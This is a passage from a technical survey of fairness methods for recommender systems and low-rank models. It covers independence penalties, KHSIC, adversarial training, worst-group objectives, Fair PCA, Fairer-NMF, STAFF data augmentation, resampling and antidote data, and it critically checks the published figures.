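|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tensor model | 0.438 | 0.096 | 0.366 | 0.033 |
| With an independence penalty | 0.300 | 0.052 | 0.200 | 0.017 |
| FATR, gradient descent | 0.418 | 0.087 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| FATR, Newton's method | 0.398 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Ordinary matrix model | 0.347 | 0.084 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
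| FATR, matrix version | 0.405 | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.004 |

With gradient descent, FATR cut the difference between the distributions by 95%, while recall fell by 5% and precision by 9%. The independence penalty, adapted from Kamishima's work, removed less than half of the difference and reduced accuracy far more than FATR did.

That comparison probably makes FATR look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues trained the penalised model entirely with gradient descent, which they describe as less effective for tensor completion than the method they used for the ordinary model and for most of FATR. FATR also had ordinary regularisation, which the other models in the table lacked. This may help explain why its matrix version was more accurate than the ordinary matrix model. When the researchers added regularisation to the competing models, those models became more accurate but less fair, and FATR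 still compared well.

Zhu and colleagues also created artificial data in which one group received between 10% and 40% of the positive ratings. FATR's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.0015 below the ordinary tensor model's when the group received 40% of positive ratings, and 0.0041 below it when the group received 10%. The loss in F1 thus grew as the groups' recorded popularity diverged, in line with Zhao's result. A further test on MovieLens, with 373 older and 323 newer films, gave similar results to the Twitter experiment.

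FATR's fairness scores, like Kamishima's, measure predictions rather than errors. One of them, MAD, is the difference in mean ratings and is easy to confuse with MADE, the difference in error. Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for white and non-white experts, so one group's loss in accuracy could be larger than the small overall loss.

### A kernel measure of dependence

A latent factor can have the same average in two groups and still favour one of them. Suppose one column of V has the values −1 and 1 for two experts in group A, and −3 and 3 for two experts in group B. Both pairs sum to zero, so the column passes FATR's test. But if recommendations depend on this column, an expert from group B always comes first, whether a user's preferences give the column a positive or a negative weight.

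Kim and Gittens (2021), in *Learning Fair Canonical Polyadical Decompositions using a Kernel Independence Criterion*, instead penalise a measure of dependence called the kernel Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or KHSIC. Their objective has the form

$$\|X-\hat X\|^2+\lambda\,\text{KHSIC}(P,S)$$

where P contains the vectors of the people or items in question and S records their groups.

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two things are. One common kernel for vectors gives 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A simple kernel for groups gives 1 to two members of the same group and 0 to members of different groups. With two groups and these kernels, the standard formula for KHSIC reduces to

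$$2\pi_A^2\pi_B^2\left(\bar k_{AA}+\bar k_{BB}-2\bar k_{AB}\right)$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the groups' shares of the people (or items), $\bar k_{AA}$ and $\bar k_{BB}$ are the average similarities within each group, and $\bar k_{AB}$ is the average similarity between members of different groups. If the vectors have the same distribution in both groups, all three averages are equal and KHSIC is zero. For the four experts above, with the kernel $e^{-\text{distance}^2/2}$, KHSIC is about 0.12, so the penalty would act on a difference that orthogonality does not detect.

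Kim and Gittens show, in theory and in experiments, that predictions come close to statistical parity when the KHSIC between the learned vectors and group membership is low. This is because a CP model's prediction for a user depends only on that user's vector and the vectors for the item and the time. If users' vectors are independent of their group, the predictions for any given item and time are too.

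The simplest version of the guarantee follows from a short calculation. If the dot product serves as the kernel for vectors, KHSIC depends only on the distance between the groups' average vectors. For any artist and month, the difference between the groups' average predictions is then at most

$$\frac{\|v\|}{\pi_A\pi_B}\sqrt{\frac{\text{KHSIC}}{2}}$$

where v is the artist's vector multiplied element by element by the month's, and ‖v‖ is its length. If ‖v‖ is 1 and KHSIC is 0.0002, the limit is 0.04 for groups of equal size. If one group makes up only 5% of users, the limit rises to 0.21. The same KHSIC score is thus a weaker assurance when one group is small. Kernels based on distance extend the comparison from averages to whole distributions.

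The guarantee does not depend on the true ratings, so it applies to missing entries as well as known ones. A penalty on the vectors therefore avoids one weakness of a gap penalty, which can have almost no gap to reduce when a model fits sparse training data closely. But errors do depend on the true ratings, so a penalty on the vectors cannot guarantee that they are equal across groups.

On artificial and real data, Kim and Gittens found that their method controlled the trade-off between parity and fit better than FATR. They plot this trade-off but measure fit only over the whole tensor, without reporting separate errors for each group. Ahn and colleagues later included the KHSIC penalty in a comparison that measures differences in error between groups.

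### Training against an adversary

Engineers can also remove group information by training a second model, the adversary, to predict each user's group from the user's vector. *FedAU2* (2025) gives the objective as

$$\min_{\Theta}\max_{\omega}\;L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda\sum_u L_{\text{adv}}\big(h_\omega(p_u),s_u\big)$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommendation loss and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss when it predicts user u's group $s_u$ from the vector $p_u$. Training adjusts the adversary's settings, ω, to make these predictions accurate. At the same time, it adjusts the recommender's settings, Θ, to make them fail while keeping the recommendations good. The method removes only the information that this particular adversary can use, so a better classifier might still recover the group.

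*LEGO* credits Ganhör and colleagues with first using this approach to remove user attributes from a recommender. Other researchers have since removed attributes by changing a model after training. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) is closer to the KHSIC method. The 2025 method trains one set of vectors to predict the sensitive attribute, then minimises the dependence between those vectors and others used to make recommendations.

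Adversarial training can also remove information about what people enjoy. Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *When Popularity Fails*, try to prevent this by giving the adversary data on whether the user chose the item. The vectors then need to exclude only the group information that this choice does not already explain. For instance, if women choose a film more often than men, the recommender may still predict that difference. *Beyond Personalization* describes the corresponding condition on predictions as removing the group's influence on errors.

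On MovieLens and a collection of book ratings, Raj and colleagues' full system improved the ranking quality of rarely chosen items by up to 69.8%. The system also generates artificial user histories that favour such items, so this gain cannot be attributed to the modified adversary alone. The item groups were film genres and book authors, so the fairness results mainly concern which items people see and do not measure whether men and women receive equally accurate predictions.

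Recommendations can become more accurate as they depend less on gender. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) used MovieLens to test several methods on recommenders built from language models. When the prompt did not state the user's gender, FUDLR scored best on both measures of gender fairness and on accuracy, while CFP did poorly on both fairness and accuracy. A method can improve both only if the original recommender was less accurate than it could have been, as in Yao and Huang's simulation.

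### Whether the recorded preferences are fair

Yao and Huang object to parity in recommendation because gender, race and age influence what people like. Removing this information from a model may therefore prevent it from recommending items that users would have liked.

*Beyond Personalization*, which Kamishima co-wrote, notes that independence allows for unfairness in the recorded feedback, as when employers rate minority applicants below their actual ability, while criteria based on equal error assume the feedback is reliable. If it is not, a model could have equally low errors for both groups and still reproduce the employers' discrimination. A fairer model would also look less accurate when tested on held-out ratings from the same employers.

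Even then, independence can overcorrect. Suppose employers rate group B one star below group A on average, and discrimination accounts for a share q of that difference. The true difference is then 1 − q stars. A model that reproduces the ratings overstates it by q, while a model that predicts equal averages understates it by 1 − q. Independence therefore brings the predicted difference closer to the truth only if discrimination accounts for more than half of the recorded difference. A limit on the difference, like the one Wang and colleagues propose, could in principle be set at 1 − q, but estimating q requires information beyond the ratings.

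Some reasons for wanting independence apply whether or not the records are accurate. A law may forbid a company to use certain information. An online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other traders may want to show that the seller's identity does not affect its rankings. Users can also ask a recommender to ignore something about them or about the items. For example, a member of a social network who wants to meet people with varied political opinions might choose friend suggestions that ignore politics, even if using political information could make the predictions more accurate.

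## Minimising the worst-served group's error

A model can satisfy a gap penalty or an independence penalty while predicting badly for everyone. A worst-group objective instead minimises the largest group error, which for two groups is

$$\max(E_A,E_B)$$

The Rawlsian designer minimises the largest group error. While group B has the higher error, the objective improves only if group B's error falls, so making predictions worse for group A does not improve it. Because the baseline model is also a candidate, the largest group error cannot exceed the baseline's if training finds the exact optimum.

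The objective is closely related to the gap penalty. When group B is worse served,

$$E_B=w_AE_A+w_BE_B+w_A(E_B-E_A)=E+w_AD$$

A worst-group objective is thus a gap penalty whose weight always equals the better-served group's share of the data. With any higher weight, raising that group's error would by itself lower the penalised loss. In the skewed worked example, the worst-group objective stops at t = 1, where the errors are 0.20 and 0.40, while a strong gap penalty continues until both are 0.50.

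*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) makes the general point that no group has a higher error under a model that minimises the largest group error than under one that gives all groups equal errors. If the equal errors are 0.50, the largest error under the first model is at most 0.50, so no group's error can exceed 0.50.

### Losses for other groups

The better-served group's error can still rise sharply. Suppose the baseline error is 0.10 for group A and 0.50 for group B, and another model has an error of 0.49 for both. The worst-group objective favours the second model, even though it almost quintuples group A's error and reduces group B's by only 0.01. If group A supplies 80% of the data, overall error rises from 0.18 to 0.49. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) therefore also provides relaxed versions of the objective, which let a designer accept a smaller gain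 for the worst-served group in exchange for better overall accuracy.

Minimising the worst-served group's error may make predictions worse for one group without improving them for any other. If group B's error cannot fall below 0.50, the objective is the same whether group A's error is 0.10 or 0.50. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* breaks such ties by minimising the highest error first, then the second highest among the models that achieve that minimum, and so on.

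The guarantee also covers only the training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that a worst-group objective fails when applied naively to large neural networks. Once a network fits its training data closely, the objective, like a gap penalty, has almost nothing left to reduce. *OxonFair* (2024) notes that worst-group methods and ordinary training give indistinguishable results in that case.

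Combining the worst-group objective with stronger regularisation or early stopping raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. A factor model with only a few ratings per user may need similar treatment.

*Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work by Wen and colleagues that used a worst-case objective to improve the experience of the worst-served users. *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (2025) shows that a worst-group requirement can amount to ordinary training with a different weight on each group, though its groups consist of items, not users.

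### Competition for limited rank

Changing the weights matters most when the groups compete for something scarce, which in a factor model is often the rank. Kassab, George and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, approximates a data table X by the product of two matrices, W and H, that contain no negative numbers. Each row of W is the vector for one person or document. Each row of H is a pattern that everyone shares, and the rank is the number of these patterns.

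Kassab and colleagues measure how closely the model reproduces the data it was fitted to, so their results are not errors on held-out entries. Group g's relative error is

$$\frac{\|X_g-W_gH\|}{\|X_g\|}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. An error of 100% is no better than predicting zero everywhere.

In their first demonstration, two groups have 500 rows each and share no features. Each row in one group copies one of six patterns, and each row in the other copies one of three. A model needs rank 9 to reproduce both groups exactly. The table shows the errors, calculated from this construction, of the best possible models at two lower ranks.

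| Model | Rank 3, six-pattern group | Rank 3, three-pattern group | Rank 6, six-pattern group | Rank 6, three-pattern group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary shared model | 100% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Shared model with lowest worst-group error | 82% | 82% | 58% | 58% |

The simpler group's data contain three patterns and the other group's contain six, so each pattern accounts for a third of the simpler group's data but only a sixth of the other group's. After Kassab and colleagues scale the features, both groups' data have the same total size, so representing a pattern from the simpler group removes twice as much squared error. The ordinary model therefore represents all three of the simpler group's patterns first. At rank 6, it can then represent only three of the other group's six.

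The worst-group model at rank 6 drops one of the simpler group's patterns to represent a fourth pattern from the other group. This leaves a third of each group's data unexplained, for a relative error of √(1/3), or 58%. The simpler group's error rises by 58 points to reduce the other group's by 13.

The experiments show the same competition. At every rank Kassab and colleagues tried, the six-pattern group lost more from sharing an ordinary NMF model. At rank 6, its error was still large, although a rank-6 model would have been enough for that group alone.

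A group can also be served worst when all the groups are equal in size and complexity. In the second demonstration, two of three groups have the same three patterns, apart from some random noise in one of them, while the third group has three patterns of its own. Ordinary NMF usually served the third group worst at ranks up to 3. Kassab and colleagues explain that the two similar groups act like one larger group, because representing a shared pattern reduces the error for both. A minority with unusual tastes could likewise be served worst even if it had supplied as many ratings as each of the other groups.

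Raising the rank would reduce the competition between groups without increasing either group's training error. With sparse ratings, however, more parameters per user also increase overfitting.

### Fair PCA

Principal component analysis, or PCA, compresses data in a similar way. It replaces each data point with d numbers, its coordinates along d shared directions, and chooses the directions that lose the least information overall. *The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) applied PCA to photographs of faces and found a higher average error for women than for men. The difference remained when women and men were sampled with equal probability, so unequal numbers were not the only cause.

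Samadi and colleagues decided against minimising the larger of the two groups' errors. If one direction represents group B perfectly and every direction is equally bad for group A, group A's error is the larger one whichever direction the model uses. Minimising the larger error then does not favour the direction that suits group B.

They instead compare each group's error with the lowest error that a d-number model could achieve for that group alone. If $A$ is group A's data, $U_A$ is the shared model's version of it and $\hat A$ is the best version from a separate model, group A's loss is

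$$\text{loss}_A=\frac{1}{|A|}\left(\|A-U_A\|^2-\|A-\hat A\|^2\right)$$

where |A| is the number of people in the group. Fair PCA minimises the larger of the two groups' losses. In the example above, group A's loss is zero in every direction, so Fair PCA chooses the direction that is best for group B.

With two groups, the best solution always gives both the same loss, even though the objective doesn't penalise a difference. To see why, suppose group A's loss were larger at the best solution. It would still be larger after a small enough change to the directions, so if such a change reduced it, the result would be a better solution. No small change can therefore reduce group A's loss. In PCA for a single group, this means the error is already as low as possible, so group A's loss is zero. Group B's smaller loss would then have to be below zero, which is impossible.

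These equal losses therefore involve no levelling down. A model with a lower loss for one group and no higher loss for the other would also minimise the larger loss, so its two losses would have to be equal. Both would then be lower than in the original solution, which could not have minimised the larger loss. With three or more groups, the losses at the best solution can differ.

Finding the best directions is difficult, so Samadi and colleagues first solve an easier problem in which the model may use a direction partially. At most two directions are partially used, and together they count as one direction. Keeping both in full means storing at most d + 1 numbers per person, the "one extra dimension" in the paper's title. The larger of the two groups' losses is then no higher than in the best d-number solution. For k groups, d + k − 1 numbers are enough.

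On the photographs, Fair PCA reduced women's loss and increased men's until the two were equal. Loss shifted similarly between education groups in data on credit card customers. A later method, in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025), finds the directions one by one. On the COMPAS data, it kept the added loss equal for two groups whenever it reduced each record to fewer than eight numbers. It ran in under three seconds on every data set tested.

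Researchers still disagree about the right measure. *On Socially Fair Low-Rank Approximation and Column Subset Selection* (2024) returns to each group's plain error, which it calls a widely accepted objective for this kind of problem.

### The Fairer-NMF objective

Kassab and colleagues adapt Fair PCA to NMF. Their method, Fairer-NMF, minimises

$$\max_g\ \frac{\|X_g-W_gH\|-O_g}{\|X_g\|}$$

where $O_g$ is the error of an ordinary NMF model of the same rank trained on group g alone. The fraction is the group's relative loss, the price it pays for sharing a model. Dividing by $\|X_g\|$ prevents a group from counting for more because it has more rows or larger numbers.

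The best NMF model for a group is hard to find, so Kassab and colleagues train five models from random starting points and use their average error as $O_g$. The main algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with random vectors W.
2. Keep W fixed and choose the shared patterns H that minimise the largest relative loss.
3. Keep H fixed and choose W to minimise the total error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group's error changes by more than 0.01% in a round.

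Standard software can solve steps 2 and 3, and neither step can increase the largest loss. The algorithm may still settle on a poor solution, because the problem as a whole has local minima that are not global. Starting from the ordinary model's vectors, rather than at random, ensures that the largest loss is no higher than that model's.

Step 3 prevents unnecessary error of a kind that a gap penalty can encourage. If group B has the largest loss, the vectors of people in group A could get worse without changing the objective, as long as group A's loss stayed below group B's. But each person's vector affects only that person's row, so step 3 can give everyone the lowest error that the shared patterns allow without raising anyone else's. One group may end up with a lower loss than another, and Kassab and colleagues call this inequality "free" because removing it would only harm the group with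 the lower loss.

Step 3 does not remove all waste, because a different set of shared patterns might serve group A better and group B equally well. The algorithm does not search for such a set once the largest loss has stopped falling.

Kassab and colleagues also offer a faster algorithm that counts how often each group has had the largest loss and gives more weight to groups with higher counts. Putting all the weight on the current worst group made the algorithm swing between groups. The faster algorithm never took longer than 129 seconds, while the main one could take over an hour. The two performed equally well on real data, but the faster one was less reliable on the artificial data.

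### Results on patients and newsgroup posts

The first real data set contains medical measurements for patients tested for heart disease, 201 labelled female and 96 labelled male. At ranks 1 to 5, separate models fitted the male group slightly better, while ordinary NMF fitted to all patients gave the two groups similar errors, so the male group had the higher loss. Fairer-NMF made the losses similar by bringing the errors back to roughly the separate models' levels.

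At low ranks, this slightly widened the gap between the groups' errors, which had been similar. Some patients, presumably in the female group, also had higher errors than under ordinary NMF. Kassab and colleagues say that the result may or may not be fair in this application. In the published version, *Fairer non-negative matrix factorization* (2026), they warn that raising some patients' errors may no longer seem fair if doctors use the model to predict disease.

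At rank 10, both groups' losses were below zero, so the shared model fitted each group better than separate models did on average. This can happen because $O_g$ is an average over imperfect training runs, not the lowest error possible.

The second data set is a sample of 1,500 posts from online newsgroups on six subjects. The smallest group has 78 posts about items for sale. At rank 20, separate models had errors between about 70% and 85%, with the sale posts lowest. With ordinary NMF on all the posts, every group's error was around 90%, and the sale posts now had the highest.

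Fairer-NMF gave all six groups similar losses and made the sale posts the best-fitted group again. The six groups' errors must therefore differ by about as much as under the separate models, around 15 percentage points, whereas ordinary NMF had kept them close together. The improvement for the sale posts probably made the fit worse for at least one other group. Ordinary NMF minimises the total squared error, so if it came close to the minimum, a large drop in the sale posts' error had to raise the error elsewhere. Spread over the 1,422 other posts, the increase could be small.

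The group's small size may explain part of this result. A separate rank-20 model has one pattern for every four sale posts, but only one for every nineteen of the 389 computer posts. It can therefore fit the sale posts closely without learning much about how people write them, which lowers $O_g$ and makes the group's loss look large. For predicting ratings, it would be safer to measure $O_g$ on held-out data, where a model trained only on a small group might do worse than the shared one.

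### Groups that are hard to fit

Fairer-NMF compares each group's error with that of the group's own best model, so a group that is hard to fit can keep a high error. Suppose separate models would have errors of 0.80 for group A and 1.20 for group B, and the shared model has errors of 0.85 and 1.25. Both errors rise by 0.05, so the groups' losses are equal, but group B's predictions are still much worse. If group B's error is high because a company recorded its members' preferences badly, Fairer-NMF treats the resulting error as normal for the group. Setting a minimum acceptable accuracy would still identify the problem.

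Equal losses can also be a poor compromise. In the first demonstration, the best Fairer-NMF solution at rank 3 has errors of 98% for the six-pattern group and 27% for the three-pattern group. Each error is 27 percentage points higher than with the group's own model. But a separate model could only have reduced the six-pattern group's error from 100% to 71%, so that group gets just two of the 29 points it could have gained. The three-pattern group's error rises from zero to 27% to achieve this two-point reduction.

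Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, found a similar problem when they predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. Knowing a person's age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, a loss of 1.8 units is modest for non-white workers but exceeds the entire possible improvement for white workers. Minimising the larger loss gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, which means the predictions for white workers were worse than if the model had ignored age and predicted the average income for everyone.

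Han and colleagues propose measuring the share of the possible improvement that each group receives:

$$\rho_g=\frac{E_g(\text{baseline})-E_g(\text{model})}{E_g(\text{baseline})-E_g(\text{best for }g)}$$

They then maximise the smallest share. In North Dakota, both groups received 57% of their possible improvement. In the rank-3 demonstration, both would receive about 36%, which leaves errors of 89% and 64% against a baseline of 100%. Groups often differ in how much they can gain. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of US state, predictor and grouping by sex or race, and found that the two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases.

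This objective also ensures that no group does worse than under the baseline. The baseline scores zero for each group, so the best model's smallest share cannot be negative. Han and colleagues use a simple baseline, such as the average outcome, but engineers could use their current model if each group has room to improve on it. An exact solution would then not raise any group's error. If no available model could lower one group's error without raising another's, the errors would stay the same.

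## Adding data for groups with few observations

A worst-group objective changes how much each group's error counts, but not the data. If a model serves a group badly because its members have supplied few ratings, more data could lower that group's error without raising anyone else's. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, found that how much a person had used the service and how popular their chosen items were strongly predicted how good their recommendations were. Both predictors varied significantly between demographic groups.

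Real ratings take time to collect, so researchers have also changed the training data by inventing entries for individual users, resampling to balance the groups, and adding artificial users or links.

### How STAFF invents entries

Ahn and colleagues call their method STAFF, for Sparse Tensor Augmentation For Fairness. One of their data sets contains exam scores, in a tensor of students by modules by exams. STAFF gives each student a synthetic copy with more scores than the student has:

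1. Train an ordinary tensor model on the real scores, which gives each student a vector.
2. Use the vectors to find each student's K nearest neighbours, with a bonus for students from the other group.
3. Give the copy some of the student's real scores, plus invented scores for exams that the neighbours took.
4. Train the model again on the real and synthetic scores, with a charge for any difference between a student's vector and the copy's.

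The similarity between students i and j is

$$s(i,j)=\gamma\cos(u_i,u_j)+(1-\gamma)\,d_{ij}$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, and $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the students belong to different groups and 0 otherwise. Suppose γ is 0.9. A student from the same group with a cosine of 0.80 scores 0.72, while a student from the other group with a cosine of 0.70 scores 0.63 + 0.10 = 0.73 and ranks higher.

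The bonus grows quickly as γ falls. At γ = 0.5, anyone from the other group with a positive cosine outranks everyone from the student's own group. At γ = 0.1, everyone from the other group ranks first, whatever the cosines. Ahn and colleagues tried four values (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1), and only 0.9 gives a real mixture of similarity and cross-group links.

Ahn and colleagues intended the links to reduce the model's bias towards the majority. But when one group is small, the bonus mostly changes the majority's neighbours. If 9% of students have a disability and similarity is unrelated to disability, about nine in ten of a disabled student's neighbours will be non-disabled even without the bonus.

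To invent a score, STAFF takes the module and exam from a neighbour, but not the neighbour's result. It averages the vectors of the student and all K neighbours and uses the model's prediction for that average vector as the score. In a CP model, this is the same as averaging the model's predictions for those people. If the model predicts 0.40 for the student and 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70 for three neighbours, the invented score is 0.60. Ahn and colleagues chose this compromise because a student with few scores has a poorly trained vector, while the neighbours' vectors alone might describe someone quite different.

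The second round of training minimises

$$\sum(x-\hat x)^2+\beta\,\text{regularisation}+\tau\sum_i\|u_i-u_i^*\|^2$$

where the first sum covers real and synthetic entries, $u_i^*$ is the vector of student i's copy, and τ sets how closely the two must match.

A simple case shows who is most affected. Suppose the model has a single number for each student, there is no ordinary regularisation, and the copy's number stays fixed at a. If a student's n real scores average m, the best value for the student is

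$$u=\frac{nm+\tau a}{n+\tau}$$

With τ = 1, the copy has a weight of one quarter for a student with three scores and about 3% for a student with thirty. Ordinary regularisation pulls the estimates for students with few scores towards zero, whereas STAFF pulls them towards those of similar students. Both can reduce variance, the source of error that a penalty on the training gap does not measure.

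### Comparing STAFF with penalties

Ahn and colleagues tested STAFF on music listening data from LastFM, exam scores from the Open University (the OULAD data set) and counts of Chicago crimes by hour, area and type.

| Data | Majority / minority | Entries, majority | Entries, minority | Average entries per user, student or area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | Men / women | 93,316 | 49,791 | 168 |
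| OULAD | No disability / disability | 10,650 | 1,092 | 3.6 |
| Chicago crime | South / north | 23,723 | 18,374 | 547 |

The data sets differ greatly in how much they need extra entries. The Chicago tensor has recorded counts in 71% of its cells, and its two groups are of similar size. To test whether a lack of data caused the gap, the researchers also used versions of each data set that kept only 10% or 5% of the minority's entries.

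They used two base models, CP decomposition and the neural model CoSTCo, both at rank 10, and split the entries into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. They compared STAFF with five other methods:

- a gap penalty on MADE, the difference between the groups' mean absolute errors
- a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions
- the KHSIC penalty, which makes the learned vectors independent of group membership
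- filling randomly chosen empty cells with a model's predictions
- DAIN, which also fills empty cells but favours the users and items with the most influence on accuracy

Ahn and colleagues criticise DAIN because it tends to add entries for people who already have many. Filling empty cells of the original tensor can also put invented values in test-set cells. STAFF avoids this by keeping its invented entries in separate copies.

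They report that STAFF had the best trade-off between squared error and MADE on every data set with both models, and they give figures for two comparisons with the gap penalty, which came second:

| Data and model | Method | Squared error | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD, CP | STAFF | 0.0242 | 0.0037 |
| OULAD, CP | Gap penalty | 0.0380 | 0.0082 |
| LastFM, CoSTCo | STAFF | 0.047 | 0.0084 |
| LastFM, CoSTCo | Gap penalty | 0.0431 | 0.0092 |

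The difference is much larger on OULAD, where students have fewer than four scores each, than on LastFM, where users have well over a hundred entries. One would expect this if STAFF works by making up for missing observations.

The tying term helped CP more than CoSTCo. With CP on OULAD, squared error and MADE were lowest when τ was between 0.01 and 10. With CoSTCo, both fell as τ decreased. Without the tying term, a copy can affect the real student only through the vectors and network settings that all students share, so much of STAFF's benefit in CoSTCo may come from changes to those shared vectors and settings. The cross-group bonus also helped, since both measures were lowest at values of γ below 1.

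### Did both groups' errors fall?

Ahn and colleagues report in only one sentence that STAFF lowered both groups' errors while its competitors raised both. This is the most important result on levelling down, but they do not give the group errors or the ordinary models' scores, which would show how far each method moved from its baseline.

On OULAD, the published figures still make part of the claim plausible. The square roots of the squared errors are 0.156 for STAFF and 0.195 for the gap penalty. If the prediction errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the average absolute errors are about 80% as large, or 0.124 for STAFF and 0.156 for the penalty. This difference of 0.03 is several times larger than either method's gap between groups, so students with and without disabilities probably both had lower errors with STAFF than with the penalty. This does not show that the penalty raised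 both groups' errors above the ordinary model's.

The smaller gap is much weaker evidence. A tenth of the scores are used for testing, so only about 109 test scores come from students with disabilities. With errors of this size, the groups' average errors would differ by about 0.008 by chance, even if the model were equally accurate for both. The gap was 0.0037 with STAFF and 0.0082 with the penalty, so neither is clearly different from zero. Removing some of these students' data makes the problem worse. When only 5% of their scores are kept, 55 remain, and if the researchers removed the data before splitting it, only five or six would be test scores.

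For LastFM, the paper describes STAFF's squared error of 0.047 as 6% lower than the penalty's 0.0431, but it is 9% higher. The intended figure may be 0.0407, which would be 6% lower. If 0.047 is correct, at least one group had a higher squared error with STAFF than with the penalty.

Two of the percentages for MADE are also wrong. The reduction is 55% on OULAD, not 59%, and 9% on LastFM, not 29%. Ahn and colleagues posted the preprint in July 2025 and have not revised it.

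Another problem with LastFM is that its recorded entries all have the value 1, meaning that a user listened to an artist at a particular time, and the paper does not mention adding zeros. If the test set contained only ones, a model could reach zero error for both groups by predicting 1 everywhere, without learning anything about users' tastes.

The paper also does not give the weight on the gap penalty. The researchers report tuning the learning rate and ordinary regularisation for every method, but they mention no search over penalty weights. Students with disabilities supply only 9% of the OULAD scores, so even a fairly small weight could be too large to rule out levelling down. The comparison is good evidence that STAFF predicted exam scores more accurately than this version of the penalty, but a better-tuned penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

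### Balancing groups by resampling

A simpler method is to train on equal amounts of data from each group. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, tried this by randomly sampling users' interactions so that the groups were equally represented. Women supply about a quarter of the MovieLens ratings, so balancing the data this way means discarding two thirds of men's ratings, which is half of all the data.

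Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reran this method and several others under a common protocol. They report both the overall error and the gap as root mean squared error in stars, so each group's error can be calculated from these two figures and women's share of the ratings. The table gives the calculated errors for men and women on MovieLens, before and after resampling.

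| Model | Overall error | Gap | Error, men | Error, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.905 → 0.914 | 0.032 → 0.027 | 0.897 → 0.907 | 0.929 → 0.934 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.881 → 0.894 | 0.032 → 0.023 | 0.873 → 0.888 | 0.905 → 0.911 |
| Similar items | 0.865 → 0.882 | 0.034 → 0.026 | 0.856 → 0.875 | 0.890 → 0.901 |
| Similar users | 0.896 → 0.911 | 0.035 → 0.025 | 0.887 → 0.905 | 0.922 → 0.930 |

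The gap narrowed in all four models, but both groups' errors rose in each. This is extreme levelling down, though the increases are small, and it happened without any penalty in the training objective. Women kept all their own ratings, but predictions for them had also relied on the men's ratings that were removed. A film's vector or average depends on everyone who has rated it, and for most films men's ratings also help predict whether women will like it.

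Results for ranked lists were similar. They were measured by NDCG, which is higher when the films a user chose in the test data are nearer the top of the list. With the similar-items method, overall NDCG fell from 0.140 to 0.134, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.038 to 0.030. Since women are 28% of users, men's score must have dropped from about 0.151 to 0.142, while women's stayed at about 0.112.

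Resampling also assumes that the smaller group gets worse predictions. Ekstrand and colleagues found that larger demographic groups sometimes got better recommendations, but not always. When MovieLens users were grouped by age, the larger group had the higher error. Balancing the data by age therefore took ratings away from the group that already had worse predictions, and Boratto and colleagues found that the error gap widened with all four models. With matrix factorisation, it grew from 0.042 to 0.045.

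Repeating data from the minority group can balance a dataset without discarding data from the majority. In *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) resampled women's listening records until there were as many as men's. Fairness improved slightly for various algorithms, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Repeating a record adds no new information. Using every rating three times is the same as giving it three times the weight, so repetition is another way to weight the groups directly. It can also weaken regularisation for the people who need it most. In the single-number model of exam scores described earlier, a student with three identical scores has a training error of 0.25 when β is 1. If each score is repeated three times, the model is fitted to nine scores and the training error drops to 0.10, although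 the student has taken only three exams.

### Adding artificial users

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018) leave the real ratings unchanged and add fake users, choosing their ratings to make the recommendations fairer. They call these added ratings antidote data. The idea comes from attacks on recommender systems, in which an attacker creates fake accounts whose ratings distort what other users see.

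Their algorithm starts with a fixed number of artificial users and initial ratings for them. It trains a matrix factorisation model on both the real and artificial ratings, then calculates how a small change in each artificial rating would affect a chosen measure of unfairness. It changes the artificial ratings in the direction that reduces unfairness, clips them to the permitted range, and trains the model again. The artificial users affect real users by changing the items' vectors.

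Adding data doesn't require changing the recommendation algorithm, so in principle someone outside the company could do it. The exact method requires full knowledge of how the recommender works, but the researchers also provide simpler versions that require less. Adding about 1% more users typically improved fairness or polarisation (how far predicted ratings differ between users) by around 50%. For a service with 6,000 users, that would be about 60 artificial accounts.

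A 50% improvement in fairness need not halve the error gap. The measure of group unfairness was the variance of the groups' mean squared errors. With two groups, this variance is

$$\frac{(E_A-E_B)^2}{4}$$

so halving it reduces the gap itself by only 29%. Like a gap penalty, this measure can also improve when the better-served group's error rises, and the search for artificial ratings has no separate term for accuracy. What limits the damage is that the recommender must still fit all the real ratings, which greatly outnumber the artificial ones.

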